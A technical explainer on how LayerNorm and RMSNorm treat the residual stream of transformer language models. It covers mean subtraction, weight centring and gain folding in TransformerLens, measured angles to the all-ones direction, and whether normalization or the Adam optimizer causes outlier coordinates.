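The argument holds only if every part of the network that reads the residual stream does so through a LayerNorm and every part that writes to it writes zero-sum vectors. A single uncentred bias would break the argument, because RMSNorm would then include the leftover all-ones component in its denominator and pass it to the block.

Post-norm models with learned gains don't meet the second condition. They apply LayerNorm to the stream itself, so the stream carries γ ⊙ z + β, whose coordinates generally do not sum to zero. For these models, Jiang and colleagues have to subtract the mean explicitly at each layer, which adds computation. Dropout on a block's output sets random coordinates to zero during training, so an output that summed to zero beforehand no longer does. This does not affect a finished model, since dropout is off at inference.

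As with any folding, training the converted weights directly could lead to a different solution. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original weights, centring them for each pass and applying the updates to the originals. GPT-2 Small models trained from scratch this way with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and CRMSNorm had very similar loss curves.

The equivalence is also only approximate in floating-point arithmetic, because rounding errors give the stream a small mean that is no longer subtracted. Jiang and colleagues warn that these discrepancies could build up in large models at low precision, though they saw no loss of accuracy in their own test.

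Centring the weights of a model trained with RMSNorm, such as Llama, would damage it, because its blocks read the all-ones component and that component counts towards the denominator. Jiang and colleagues stress that their converted models are not the same as Llama for this reason. One can rewrite a Llama-type model with LayerNorm, but only by making the stream one coordinate wider, which gives LayerNorm a spare direction to discard.

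### Centring in TransformerLens

Many interpretability researchers have used converted weights, perhaps without noticing, through TransformerLens, a software library that exposes the internal activations of language models. According to the documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the option `center_writing_weights` is on by default and subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream. The developers' notes, *further comments*, explain that a LayerNorm model never uses the all-ones direction, so its width is in effect one less than it appears. The developers write that they have no idea why losing that dimension would help a model.

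The option doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the activations in the residual stream. A linear classifier trained on the raw stream has no LayerNorm in front of it, so it may rely on the all-ones component and give different answers on the centred version. The library version used to produce a set of activations therefore matters. TransformerLens 3 loads the original weights by default and deprecates the older class that centred them, although a compatibility mode restores the old behaviour.

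A second default option, `center_unembed`, also subtracts a mean but is unrelated to LayerNorm. The unembedding W_U produces V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) yield identical probabilities. Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary from W_U therefore changes the logits but not the probabilities. The all-ones vector here has V entries and lies in the space of logits, not in the residual stream. According to TransformerLens, this centering makes it easier to see what a component contributes to a prediction, because a component that raises every logit equally no longer appears to matter.

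The library can also centre the matrices that read from the stream, once it has folded in the gains. LayerNorm's output is zero-sum before the gain, so whatever such a matrix would do with an all-ones input never comes into play. With M_V for the matrix that subtracts the mean of V numbers, the three operations are:

| Weights | Replacement | Why predictions stay the same | Safe with RMSNorm? |
|---|---|---|---|
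| Matrices that write to the stream | MW_out | the next LayerNorm would remove the mean anyway | no |
| Matrices that read from the stream | W_in M | LayerNorm's output has no mean | no |
| Unembedding, over the vocabulary | M_V W_U | softmax ignores a constant added to all logits | yes |

### Sparse vectors become dense

Mean subtraction is a nuisance if someone wants the coordinate axes to mean something, though it seems almost harmless when a model can keep its stream in any basis. The projection sends (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), turning one nonzero coordinate into four. After the division, LayerNorm gives about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), whereas RMSNorm gives (2, 0, 0, 0). In a wide stream the new entries are small but nonzero, and their size depends on all the other coordinates.

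Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI had to deal with this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss.

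Their first stated reason for using RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm is to ensure that zero has "a privileged meaning in the residual stream". This matches the arithmetic above. RMSNorm maps zero to zero, so a coordinate that no component has written to contributes nothing to the next block. LayerNorm would map that coordinate to minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

Gao and colleagues' second reason is that they can fold an RMSNorm gain into the next weight matrix without adding nonzero weights. The gain multiplies each column by a number, which leaves the zeros in place. Folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the writing matrices would have undone the sparsity. Most of their models had a stream of 2,048 coordinates, and centring would make a neuron that writes to four coordinates write to all 2,048, unless its four weights summed to zero.

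These models get their privileged basis from sparsity, not from RMSNorm. Rotating a sparse matrix generally fills in its zeros, so training favours solutions that fit the existing axes. Gao and colleagues also found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as they made the weights sparser. RMSNorm suits such a model because it has no preferred direction, while LayerNorm's preferred direction is an equal mixture of all the axes, which sparse weights tend to keep separate.

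## Do trained models use the all-ones direction?

No block in a LayerNorm model can read the all-ones component, but the stream may still carry a large one. In most of the LayerNorm and RMSNorm models that researchers have measured, the component is small, about the size expected by chance. But the size of a component doesn't establish whether its direction is useful.

### Angles in seven models

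Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured the angle between the hidden vectors and **1** at every layer. At 90° a vector's coordinates average zero, so mean subtraction leaves the vector unchanged. The last column of the table gives the spread expected for random vectors. The cosine of the angle between a random vector and a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so near 90° the angle itself has a standard deviation of about 57°/√d.

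| Model | Normalization | d | Angle with **1** (mean ± standard deviation) | Chance spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.48° ± 3.20° | 1.4° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.63° ± 1.84° | 1.3° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.88° ± 1.84° | 1.3° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.74° ± 1.68° | 0.9° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.27° ± 1.58° | 0.9° |
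| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.47° ± 0.15° | 0.9° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.01° ± 0.15° | 0.9° |

Six of the average angles, including those for both Llama models, which never subtract a mean, are within 1.5 standard deviations of 90°, using the standard deviation expected for random vectors. GPT-2 XL's average of 101.48° is eight standard deviations away. The cosine of that angle is −0.20, so the all-ones direction accounts for about a fifth of a typical vector's length, or 4% of its squared length.

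Replacing GPT-2 XL's LayerNorms with RMSNorms, without changing the weights, would shift every normalized coordinate by about −0.2, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. Normalized coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and the next weight matrix was not trained on inputs with that shift. So although Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm, this doesn't follow for GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J the shift would be only about 0.02, which is probably harmless, but Gupta and colleagues measured angles and did not test the effect on predictions.

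The spreads are roughly one and a half to two times the chance value in the LayerNorm models and about a sixth of it in the Llama models. Random vectors are a crude baseline, because the hidden vectors at a given layer tend to share a large common component. If that component is nearly perpendicular to **1**, most of the vectors will be too, so a million tokens provide far fewer than a million independent tests.

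### Presence and use

In thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so even if a direction carried an important feature on a few tokens, its average angle to the hidden vectors would be close to 90°.

In the published version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues also measured angles to two arbitrary vectors as a control. These angles averaged 90° too, with no significant difference from those to the all-ones vector. Gupta and colleagues take this as further evidence that removing the all-ones component is unnecessary. The result does show that the direction is ordinary, but an RMSNorm model presumably uses some of the information along an arbitrary direction, since such a direction overlaps slightly with many features. The angle therefore can't distinguish an unused direction from an ordinary one. A better test would be to delete the all-ones component from Llama's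 residual stream and measure how much the loss rises.

LayerNorm removes the all-ones component from each block's input, so the blocks of a LayerNorm model can't use it. This is true even of GPT-2 XL, which has by far the largest all-ones component in the table. Llama uses RMSNorm, which doesn't remove the component, so its blocks can read all of it, though there is very little.

A large unused component could arise as a by-product of training. Because the loss of a LayerNorm model doesn't depend on the all-ones component, the gradient for each column of a block's output matrix sums to zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the column's sum unchanged. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of each weight separately. On its first step it keeps little more than the signs, so it turns (3, −1, −1, −1) into a multiple of (1, −1, −1, −1), which no longer sums to zero. Adam can therefore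 push the stream along **1** even though this doesn't affect the loss. This may be one source of GPT-2 XL's all-ones component.

LayerNorm's gain also moves the empty direction. After the gain, the coordinates of the output are γᵢzᵢ (plus a bias), and they no longer sum to zero even though the zᵢ do. The output instead has no variation along γ⁻¹ = (1/γ₁, ..., 1/γ_d), because

Σ (1/γᵢ)(γᵢzᵢ) = Σ zᵢ = 0.

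*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* confirms this prediction on nine LayerNorm models and finds no such direction in five RMSNorm models. In Pythia-1B, the cosine between the emptiest direction of the final LayerNorm's output and **1** fell from 1.000 at the first training step to 0.991 at the end, as the gains drifted apart. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the gains vary so much that γ⁻¹, the direction LayerNorm's output leaves empty, is nearly orthogonal to **1**, with a cosine of 0.007.

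### Does attention need the projection?

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) argues that attention benefits from both parts of LayerNorm, the projection and the scaling.

Brody and colleagues absorb an attention head's matrices into the query and leave out the gain and bias, so the key is the normalized vector. The components of every key then sum to zero, and a query c**1** gives each key the score c**1**ᵀk = 0. Because the scores are equal, the head averages over all tokens with equal weights, regardless of their content.

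Averaging is useful for finding the most common token in a sequence. To test this, Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer, single-head transformer with an 8-coordinate stream on sequences of 50 tokens from 20 classes. The model had to output the majority class at every position. Over ten random seeds, models with the full LayerNorm learned to point their queries along **1**. Models without the projection also learned the task, but took three times as many training steps.

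The projection made the task easier to learn, but it did not make a new computation possible, because a head can always attend equally to any set of keys by setting its query to zero. The all-ones direction isn't essential either, and Brody and colleagues ask why LayerNorm should use **1** instead of a direction that each layer learns. An RMSNorm model could reserve a direction by writing nothing to it, and then point queries along it. This would use one dimension of the stream, which is an eighth of the total in the toy model and 1/4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The smaller share in larger models fits Brody and colleagues' report that the effects appear mainly in small models.

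### Does attention need the scaling?

The argument for scaling is about keys that no query can select. Suppose a key k is a weighted average of other keys, k = Σ wᵢkᵢ, with positive weights that sum to 1. For any query q,

q·k = Σ wᵢ(q·kᵢ),

so the score of k is an average of the other scores and can't exceed the largest of them. With keys at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), for example, a fifth key at (0.2, 0.1) never gets the highest score. If all keys have the same length and point in different directions, this can't happen, because a query pointing along any one key gives that key the highest score.

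Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2-style language model, again with 8 coordinates, on Wikipedia. Without scaling, 51.0%, 32.2%, 34.7% and 36.8% of the keys in the four layers were unselectable. With scaling, no keys were unselectable, and the model reached a lower loss.

This half of the argument carries over to RMSNorm, which puts its output on a sphere just as LayerNorm does. It also holds with gains, unless some are zero, because stretching a sphere into an ellipsoid does not put any point inside the others. The benefit in a large model is less certain. Brody and colleagues expect few unselectable keys in high dimensions even without scaling. Each head in a large model also projects the normalized vector from thousands of coordinates to perhaps 128, which flattens the sphere. When a globe is flattened onto the plane of its equator, the north pole lands in the middle of the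 other points. A key can therefore be selectable in the full space but not by a particular head.

### Training with and without centring

An angle measured in a finished model is weak evidence about whether mean subtraction helped during training. To study this, Gupta and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the same data, using LayerNorm in one model of each pair and RMSNorm in the other. In both 1-billion-parameter models, the average angle between the hidden vectors and **1** was 90° at every checkpoint. The RMSNorm model therefore did not build up a large mean that LayerNorm would have removed. Centring could still affect the speed or result of learning, but testing that requires comparing the models' losses.

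Theory suggests that centring should have little effect on a wide model. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) shows that the mean across a layer's units is zero at initialization, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm start out equivalent. Chun (2026), in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, calculates how centring affects the next weight matrix, W. If W has m rows and d columns and every input sums to zero, adding a multiple of **1**ᵀ to any row changes no output, so the data don't determine the weights along m directions. Chun proves that this lowers the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity, from md/2 to m(d − 1)/2, while RMSNorm leaves it at md/2. For d = 4,096 the reduction is about 0.02%. The proof covers a single linear layer with squared loss, and Chun only conjectures that the result extends to deep networks.

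*Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) finds a similarly small difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm in what a network can approximate. Its construction for RMSNorm adds one coordinate that keeps the denominator nearly constant. The LayerNorm construction needs a second added coordinate so that the vector still sums to zero, but its error is of the same order.

The case for centring comes mainly from Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. They trained plain multilayer networks on two image-classification tasks and found that LayerNorm kept the length of the last layer's input within a narrower range than RMSNorm did. They then compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm with weights centred at every training step, as in Jiang and colleagues' conversion. On a small translation task, ordinary RMSNorm fell behind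 the other two after the first 100 of 1,000 epochs, and on news classification it trained less stably. Two other tests gave these results:

| Test | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm, centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny on ImageNet-100, accuracy | 57.27% | 57.08% | 57.77% |
| Swin-Tiny on ImageNet-100, test loss | 3.352 | 3.350 | 3.232 |
| 350M GPT fine-tuned on Alpaca, test loss | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

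Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer, and Alpaca is a dataset of instructions and responses. In all three cases, the GPT model was pretrained with LayerNorm.

The first and last columns help show how much weight to give the other differences. Guo and colleagues prove that LayerNorm and RMSNorm with centred weights train identically when the equivalence is exact, though in practice dropout breaks it. These two nearly equivalent methods differ by 0.50 percentage points on ImageNet-100, more than the 0.19 between LayerNorm and ordinary RMSNorm. The fine-tuning losses show the same pattern, so the table gives no good evidence that centring itself helps.

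The results on plain networks may not transfer to language models either, because the mean subtraction happens in a different place. Guo and colleagues' networks normalize between the weight matrix and the activation function, so centring acts directly on the activation function's input. A pre-norm transformer normalizes before the weight matrix, and multiplying by that matrix can give the activation function's inputs a nonzero mean again. *Bug or Feature²* describes an effect that pushes these inputs negative. Activation functions such as ReLU have mostly positive outputs, which early in training drive the following weights negative, and those weights make the inputs to later activation functions more negative. Across several kinds of network, including a small GPT, typically 60% to 80% of those inputs were negative. The exception was a ResNet image classifier whose batch normalization subtracts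 a mean immediately before the activation function.

Direct comparisons of LayerNorm and RMSNorm in language models mostly find no difference, or a small advantage for RMSNorm. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that swapping the two in a 400-million-parameter transformer made no notable difference to performance, which agrees with earlier results from the developers of OLMo. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the two performed comparably overall in models trained on logic problems. The widest gap in its accuracy tables is 92.5% for RMSNorm against 79.9% for LayerNorm, in models with MLP blocks. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) reports a perplexity of 28.02 with RMSNorm and 30.93 with LayerNorm for Avey, a 153-million-parameter language model, although its average scores on seven benchmarks were close, at 40.36 and 39.74. Avey has no attention, so this result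 bears only indirectly on transformers.

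## Do the learned per-coordinate gains single out the axes?

On their own, unequal gains single out the axes, because multiplying each coordinate by its own number stretches space along the coordinate axes. In most pre-norm models, though, the next weight matrix can absorb the gains, and the resulting model computes the same function in any rotated basis. The gains can still affect which solution training finds, and in models that normalize a block's output, no weight matrix directly follows the gains to absorb them.

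### A stretch along the axes

The vector (3, 4) normalizes to √2·(0.6, 0.8). Gains of (2, 1) turn this into √2·(1.2, 0.8), and a 90° rotation then gives √2·(−0.8, 1.2). Rotating first gives (−4, 3), which normalizes to √2·(−0.8, 0.6), and the gains then give √2·(−1.6, 0.6). The two results differ in both direction and length, with lengths of 2.04 and 2.42.

The gains form the diagonal matrix D = diag(γ). The entry in row i and column j is γᵢQᵢⱼ in DQ and Qᵢⱼγⱼ in QD, so the two products are equal only if Qᵢⱼ is zero wherever γᵢ and γⱼ differ. A rotation therefore commutes with the gains only if it doesn't mix coordinates that have different gains. If all the gains are different, only sign flips commute with them. Reordering the coordinates also works if one reorders the gains in the same way.

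LayerNorm's bias β singles out one direction, as mean subtraction does, rather than a set of axes, because adding β commutes with Q only if Qβ = β.

### Folding the gain and the bias

Folding replaces the next layer's weights W with WD and its bias b with b + Wβ. If W is the single row (1, 1) and the gains are (2, 1), the folded row is (2, 1). With RMSNorm and the input (3, 4), the folded and unfolded versions both give 2√2, or about 2.83.

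The TransformerLens document *further comments* says that it never makes sense to treat the gain and W as separate objects. This is sound advice for a trained model, because doubling γᵢ and halving column i of W leaves the model's output unchanged. A large gain on a coordinate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the block relies on that coordinate.

The library's option for this is `fold_ln`. In the code of its older model class, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* reproduces, the function goes through the normalization layers one by one:

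| Normalization layer | Matrices that absorb the gain | Biases that absorb β |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | query, key and value matrices | query, key and value biases |
| Before the MLP | input matrix, and the gate matrix if there is one | input bias |
| Before the unembedding | unembedding | unembedding bias |

The function folds in β before the gain because the new bias must include Wβ, computed with the original W. If it folded the gain into W first, the same multiplication would give WDβ. RMSNorm has no β, so the function folds in only the gain.

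For LayerNorm, the function also centres the matrices that read from the stream, but it must fold the gain into each matrix W first. Before folding, W's input (ignoring the bias) has no component along the vector with entries 1/γᵢ, but it can have one along the all-ones vector. For example, with gains of (2, 1), LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−2, 1), which is perpendicular to (1/2, 1) but not to (1, 1).

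The older code skips mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many expert MLPs, and warns that their gains can't be folded. Folding them is mathematically possible, but every expert and the router would have to absorb the same gain. The code also warns against processing weights stored at less than 32-bit precision, since folding is exact only up to rounding.

An analysis that omits the gain can give wrong results. The logit lens and direct logit attribution both multiply a vector from the residual stream by the unembedding W_U to find which next tokens the vector makes more likely. The model applies the final gain first, so the right matrix is W_U D. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore recommends folded weights for both methods and warns that the raw weights give wrong attributions. The page advises against folded weights when the logits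 must match the original model's, but folding alone doesn't change the logits beyond rounding error. Centring the unembedding, which the same mode does by default, does change them.

### Fold first, then rotate

Each normalization layer learns its own gains, but the whole network must use one rotation Q. Llama-2-7B has two normalizations in each of its 32 layers and one at the end, so the same Q must be used with all 65 gain vectors.

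In rotated coordinates, a gain D becomes QDQᵀ. For gains of (2, 1) and a rotation by 45°, this matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. A gain layer stores only one number per coordinate, so it can't represent the off-diagonal 0.5. A Q that mixes only coordinates with equal gains would avoid the problem, but those coordinates would need equal gains in every one of the 65 layers.

If the analyst first folds the gains into the weights, layer ℓ applies W_ℓD_ℓ to the normalized vector, and the rotation changes this matrix to W_ℓD_ℓQᵀ. This works however much the gains differ between layers. In the small example, the 90° rotation turns the folded row (2, 1) into (−1, 2). Applied to √2·(−0.8, 0.6), the new row gives 2.83, the same as before the rotation. Rotating the unfolded row (1, 1) and leaving the gains in place gives 3.11.

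*ConQuR* (2026) rotates a model's activations so that they remain usable when stored in few bits. It first merges the gains into the weights, then applies one rotation shared by all layers. Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced the gains with a single number, but they probably didn't need to, because merging the gains into the weights gives the same symmetry without changing what the model computes.

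### The same functions, different training

A gain-free model can compute any function that a model with gains can, because setting the gains to 1 and replacing W with WD leaves the function unchanged. The gain-free model works equally well in every rotated basis. So the set of functions that the architecture can express has no preferred axes, provided that the matrices reading from the stream can take any values.

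But training adjusts γ and W separately, and the result of a step depends on how their product is split between them. Suppose a weight w = 1 has gain γ = 2, the loss has slope 1 with respect to their product, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the folded model, one step of gradient descent lowers the product from 2 to 1.9. In the original model, the slope is 2 with respect to w and 1 with respect to γ, so the step lowers w to 0.8 and γ to 1.9, and their product to 1.52.

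For a whole matrix, let wᵢ be column i of W, let vᵢ = γᵢwᵢ be the folded column, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to vᵢ. With a small learning rate η, one step changes vᵢ by

−η gᵢ in the folded model, and

−η ( γᵢ² gᵢ + (wᵢ·gᵢ) wᵢ ) in the original.

The factor γᵢ² makes columns with large gains learn faster. The other term is present even when every gain starts at 1. It treats each column separately, and columns correspond to coordinates of the stream, so it depends on the axes. In a gain-free model trained with plain gradient descent, rotating the model before training simply rotates the training path and the solution it reaches, but this is no longer true with trainable gains.

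Weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero by penalizing their squares, can explicitly favor some rotations of the stream over others. If it applies to both W and γ, column i adds ‖wᵢ‖² + γᵢ² to the penalty. For a fixed product vᵢ = γᵢwᵢ, this equals ‖vᵢ‖²/γᵢ² + γᵢ², which has a minimum of 2‖vᵢ‖. The minimum total penalty is therefore twice the sum of the column lengths, which changes under rotation. For a block that reads the stream through the single row (3, 4), this minimum is 2·(3 + 4) = 14, but rotating the stream so that the row becomes (5, 0) lowers it to 10. In the folded model, the penalty is the sum of squares, which is 25 in both cases.

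So decay on the gains rewards a block for reading along a few axes. How large the effect is in practice is unclear. Many training recipes exempt gains from decay, and since all blocks share the stream, the rotation that suits one of them may not suit the others. The way a model stores its gains matters too. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma2 provider* lists zero-centred gains for Gemma 2, meaning that the stored parameter is γ − 1. Decay on that parameter would pull the gains towards 1, where the layer treats all directions alike. (It also means that anyone folding Gemma's gains has to add the 1 back.)

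Fine-tuning is a clearer case in which folding changes what happens next. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes this for two methods that adjust only part of a model. PiSSA trains the part of each weight matrix that belongs to its largest singular values. That part differs between W and WD, so folding changes what gets trained. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies W by a trainable orthogonal matrix R, so the original model can reach WRD and the folded one WDR. In the common version of OFT, R acts on separate blocks of coordinates, and these two sets of reachable matrices are the same only if the gains are constant within each block. Otherwise, the two models can reach different sets of solutions even though they start out behaving identically.

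Some designers fold the gains into the next weights before training. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model collaboratively without any participant holding usable weights. The method has to change the basis of the residual stream during training, so it folds the gains at the start. The paper notes that, for training, this amounts to removing them.

### Tied embeddings

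Many models use one matrix both as the embedding table and, transposed, as the unembedding. GPT-2 does this and, according to NVIDIA, so does Gemma 2. The final gain should be folded only into the unembedding, because the embedding writes to the stream before any normalization, so folding turns one matrix into two. TransformerLens copies the unembedding before it processes the weights, so that the changes don't reach the embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the copy adds about 39 million parameters to the model's 124 million. If someone then continues training, it can update the two matrices differently.

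Rotation alone would leave the embedding and unembedding tied. If E has the token embeddings as its columns, the tied unembedding is Eᵀ. Rotating the residual stream by Q turns E into QE and the unembedding into EᵀQᵀ, which is the transpose of QE.

In a tied model, the final gain restricts which rotations can leave the logits unchanged. The original model's logits are EᵀD r(x). A copy rotated by Q that is also tied, with final gains D′, produces EᵀQᵀD′Q r(x). If the embeddings span the whole space and the stream can point in any direction, the two agree only when D′ = QDQᵀ, and a gain layer can represent that matrix only if it is diagonal. When the final gains are all different, Q can only reorder coordinates and flip signs.

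So a tied model with unequal final gains does single out the axes, because it rescales the token vectors along them between the input embedding and the final readout. This seems a weak reason for features to align with the axes, since it involves only that last step, and an analyst can still rotate the model freely by storing separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Gains on a block's output

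The standard pre-norm block adds its output to the stream directly. Some models normalize the output first:

u = x + D r(Attention(x))

OLMo 2 has this layout (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*), and OLMo 3 and 3.1 keep it (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo3 module*). Gemma 2 and Grok normalize on both sides of each block (Tan, *pre post norm*).

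No later matrix can absorb an output gain, because the next operation is the addition, and D applies only to this block's contribution, not to the rest of the sum. The block's output matrix W_out can't absorb it either, because the division comes between W_out and the gain. If the output before normalization is (3, 4) and the gains are (2, 1), the block writes √2·(1.2, 0.8), which has length 2.04. With the gains moved into W_out, the block would normalize (6, 4) and write √2·(0.83, 0.55), which has length 1.41. The direction is unchanged, but the length is too small by a factor of 1.44. For (4, 3) the factor is 1.71, so no constant factor can correct the length.

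*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out that the usual rotation then no longer preserves the function. Replacing W_out with QW_out makes the block write DQ r(·), but the rotated stream needs QD r(·). The block's contributions to the stream lie on an ellipsoid whose axes are the coordinate axes. In a pre-norm model, the gain creates such an ellipsoid only in the copy that a block reads. If the contributions can point in every direction, a rotated model needs a rotated ellipsoid, and a diagonal gain can produce one only if Q maps coordinate axes to coordinate axes. The continuous, d(d − 1)/2-dimensional family of equivalent models shrinks to a finite set of reorderings and sign flips, unless some coordinates have gains of equal size in every layer.

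In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, therefore, the architecture fixes a basis, and not merely the training procedure, but the preference for that basis is mild. W_out can already produce any direction that the gain can, so the gain only makes a contribution's length depend on its direction, with longer contributions along axes that have large gains. If the gains are nearly equal, the ellipsoid is nearly a sphere and the preference almost vanishes. Replacing D with the full matrix QD also restores the symmetry, but adds a d × d multiplication to each block.

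Output norms also make it easy to introduce errors when analyzing or modifying a model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) splits the residual stream into the contributions of individual blocks, which should add up to the whole. On Llama and Qwen models, these can be recorded at the output of the attention or MLP module. On Gemma 2, contributions recorded there failed to add up, with a median relative error of 0.94, because the model applies another RMSNorm to the module's output before adding it to the stream. Recording after that RMSNorm reduced the error to 8 × 10⁻⁸. The same layer name can also refer to norms in different places. `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the attention output in Gemma 2 but the MLP's input in Llama. TransformerLens uses `ln1` for the norm before attention in most models but for the one after it in OLMo 2, where folding its gain into the query, key and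 value matrices would change the function the model computes.

An output norm can be folded approximately. To save computation when the model runs, *Pangu Light* (2025) replaces the varying denominator of each output norm in the Pangu language models with a fixed average and merges that average into the gain. The norm then only multiplies each coordinate by a constant, so W_out can absorb it, which removes the obstacle to rotation. But the new model doesn't compute quite the same function, because each contribution's length now varies with the size of the block's raw output.

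## Does LayerNorm cause the outlier coordinates in trained models?

LayerNorm is not the main cause of outlier coordinates, which appear at full strength even in models whose normalization treats all directions alike. Most of the evidence points to the Adam optimizer. LayerNorm's learned gains may still contribute. In one set of experiments, outliers disappeared under a modified version of Adam but returned when the model had separate gains for each coordinate.

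### A model with no preferred axes

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested LayerNorm on a 200-million-parameter language model with a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They first checked that the model had outliers like those Dettmers found. They called a value an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6, and counted the coordinates that held at least one outlier in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates.

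This count depends on the threshold and on the overall size of the stream, so they also measured kurtosis, which was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same vectors as a control, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. A random rotation has this effect on any vector because it gives the vector a random direction, for which the expected kurtosis is 3(d − 1)/(d + 1), or 2.995 for d = 1,280. The high kurtosis therefore came from how the vectors lay relative to the coordinate axes.

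Elhage and colleagues then trained a model that used RMSNorm with a single learned gain, which has no preferred axes. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

So a model can develop outliers without mean subtraction or a separate gain for each coordinate. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for normalization, because the new model still divided by the norm. That division can't favor any axis, but it could help a coordinate grow once something else favors it.

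### Ruling out rounding error

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In 16-bit half precision, 2048 + 1 gives 2048, so a small feature can vanish if it shares a coordinate with a large one. A model could avoid this by giving its large features their own coordinates.

The new normalization layer made this easy to test, because rotating the whole model should now change only the rounding errors. When Elhage and colleagues applied random rotations to the trained model, the loss rose slightly on average, but the increase was tiny compared with the baseline loss of about 3.02, and smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds. The trained model therefore didn't depend on its large features lying along the axes.

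Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary widely in size. To check this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb these rotations, so both models could express the same functions as the baseline. Both matched the baseline's loss to within noise.

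They measured kurtosis in the stream, and again after the rotation, just before the first matrix of each MLP block:

| Model | Along the stream's axes | Along the weight matrices' axes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | high | high (same axes) |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | high |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

In exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation model is the baseline with its stream written in other coordinates. The two models differ only in the axes along which the stream's additions, and their rounding errors, happen. If those errors caused the outliers, the outliers would line up with the stream's axes. They lined up with the weight matrices' axes instead, which is strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

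With independent rotations, the blocks no longer shared any axes, and the outliers almost disappeared. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one layer has only a small effect on its own, and that large outliers emerge when all the layers use the same axes.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" presents Adam as the suspected cause. Adam adjusts each weight according to that weight's own gradient history, so it depends on the axes of the weight matrices. But the paper reaches Adam by elimination and does not test a model trained with another optimizer. It states that Adam cannot be conclusively blamed and that some unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

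### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from the parameters θ, so a step is θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Suppose someone rotates the parameters to Qθ and rewrites the loss to match. The gradient becomes Qg, and the next step gives

Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg),

which is the original result, rotated. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give this proof for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step. It extends to SGD with momentum, which uses a weighted sum of past gradients.

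Rotating a transformer's residual stream multiplies each weight matrix that reads from or writes to it by an orthogonal matrix, so it also rotates the full list of weights. If the weights start as independent Gaussians with equal variance within each matrix, every rotated version of the starting model is equally likely. SGD preserves this symmetry, so in a model without separate gains, every rotated version of the trained model is also equally likely. The expected kurtosis is then about 3, by the same calculation as for the random-rotation control.

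Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). It then updates the parameter by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε).

Here ε is a small constant, and m and v include a correction for having started at zero. Adam gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than gradient descent would. The squaring breaks the symmetry, because squaring the entries of a rotated gradient is not the same as rotating the squared entries. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), Adam is still equivariant to reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, but not to rotations in general.

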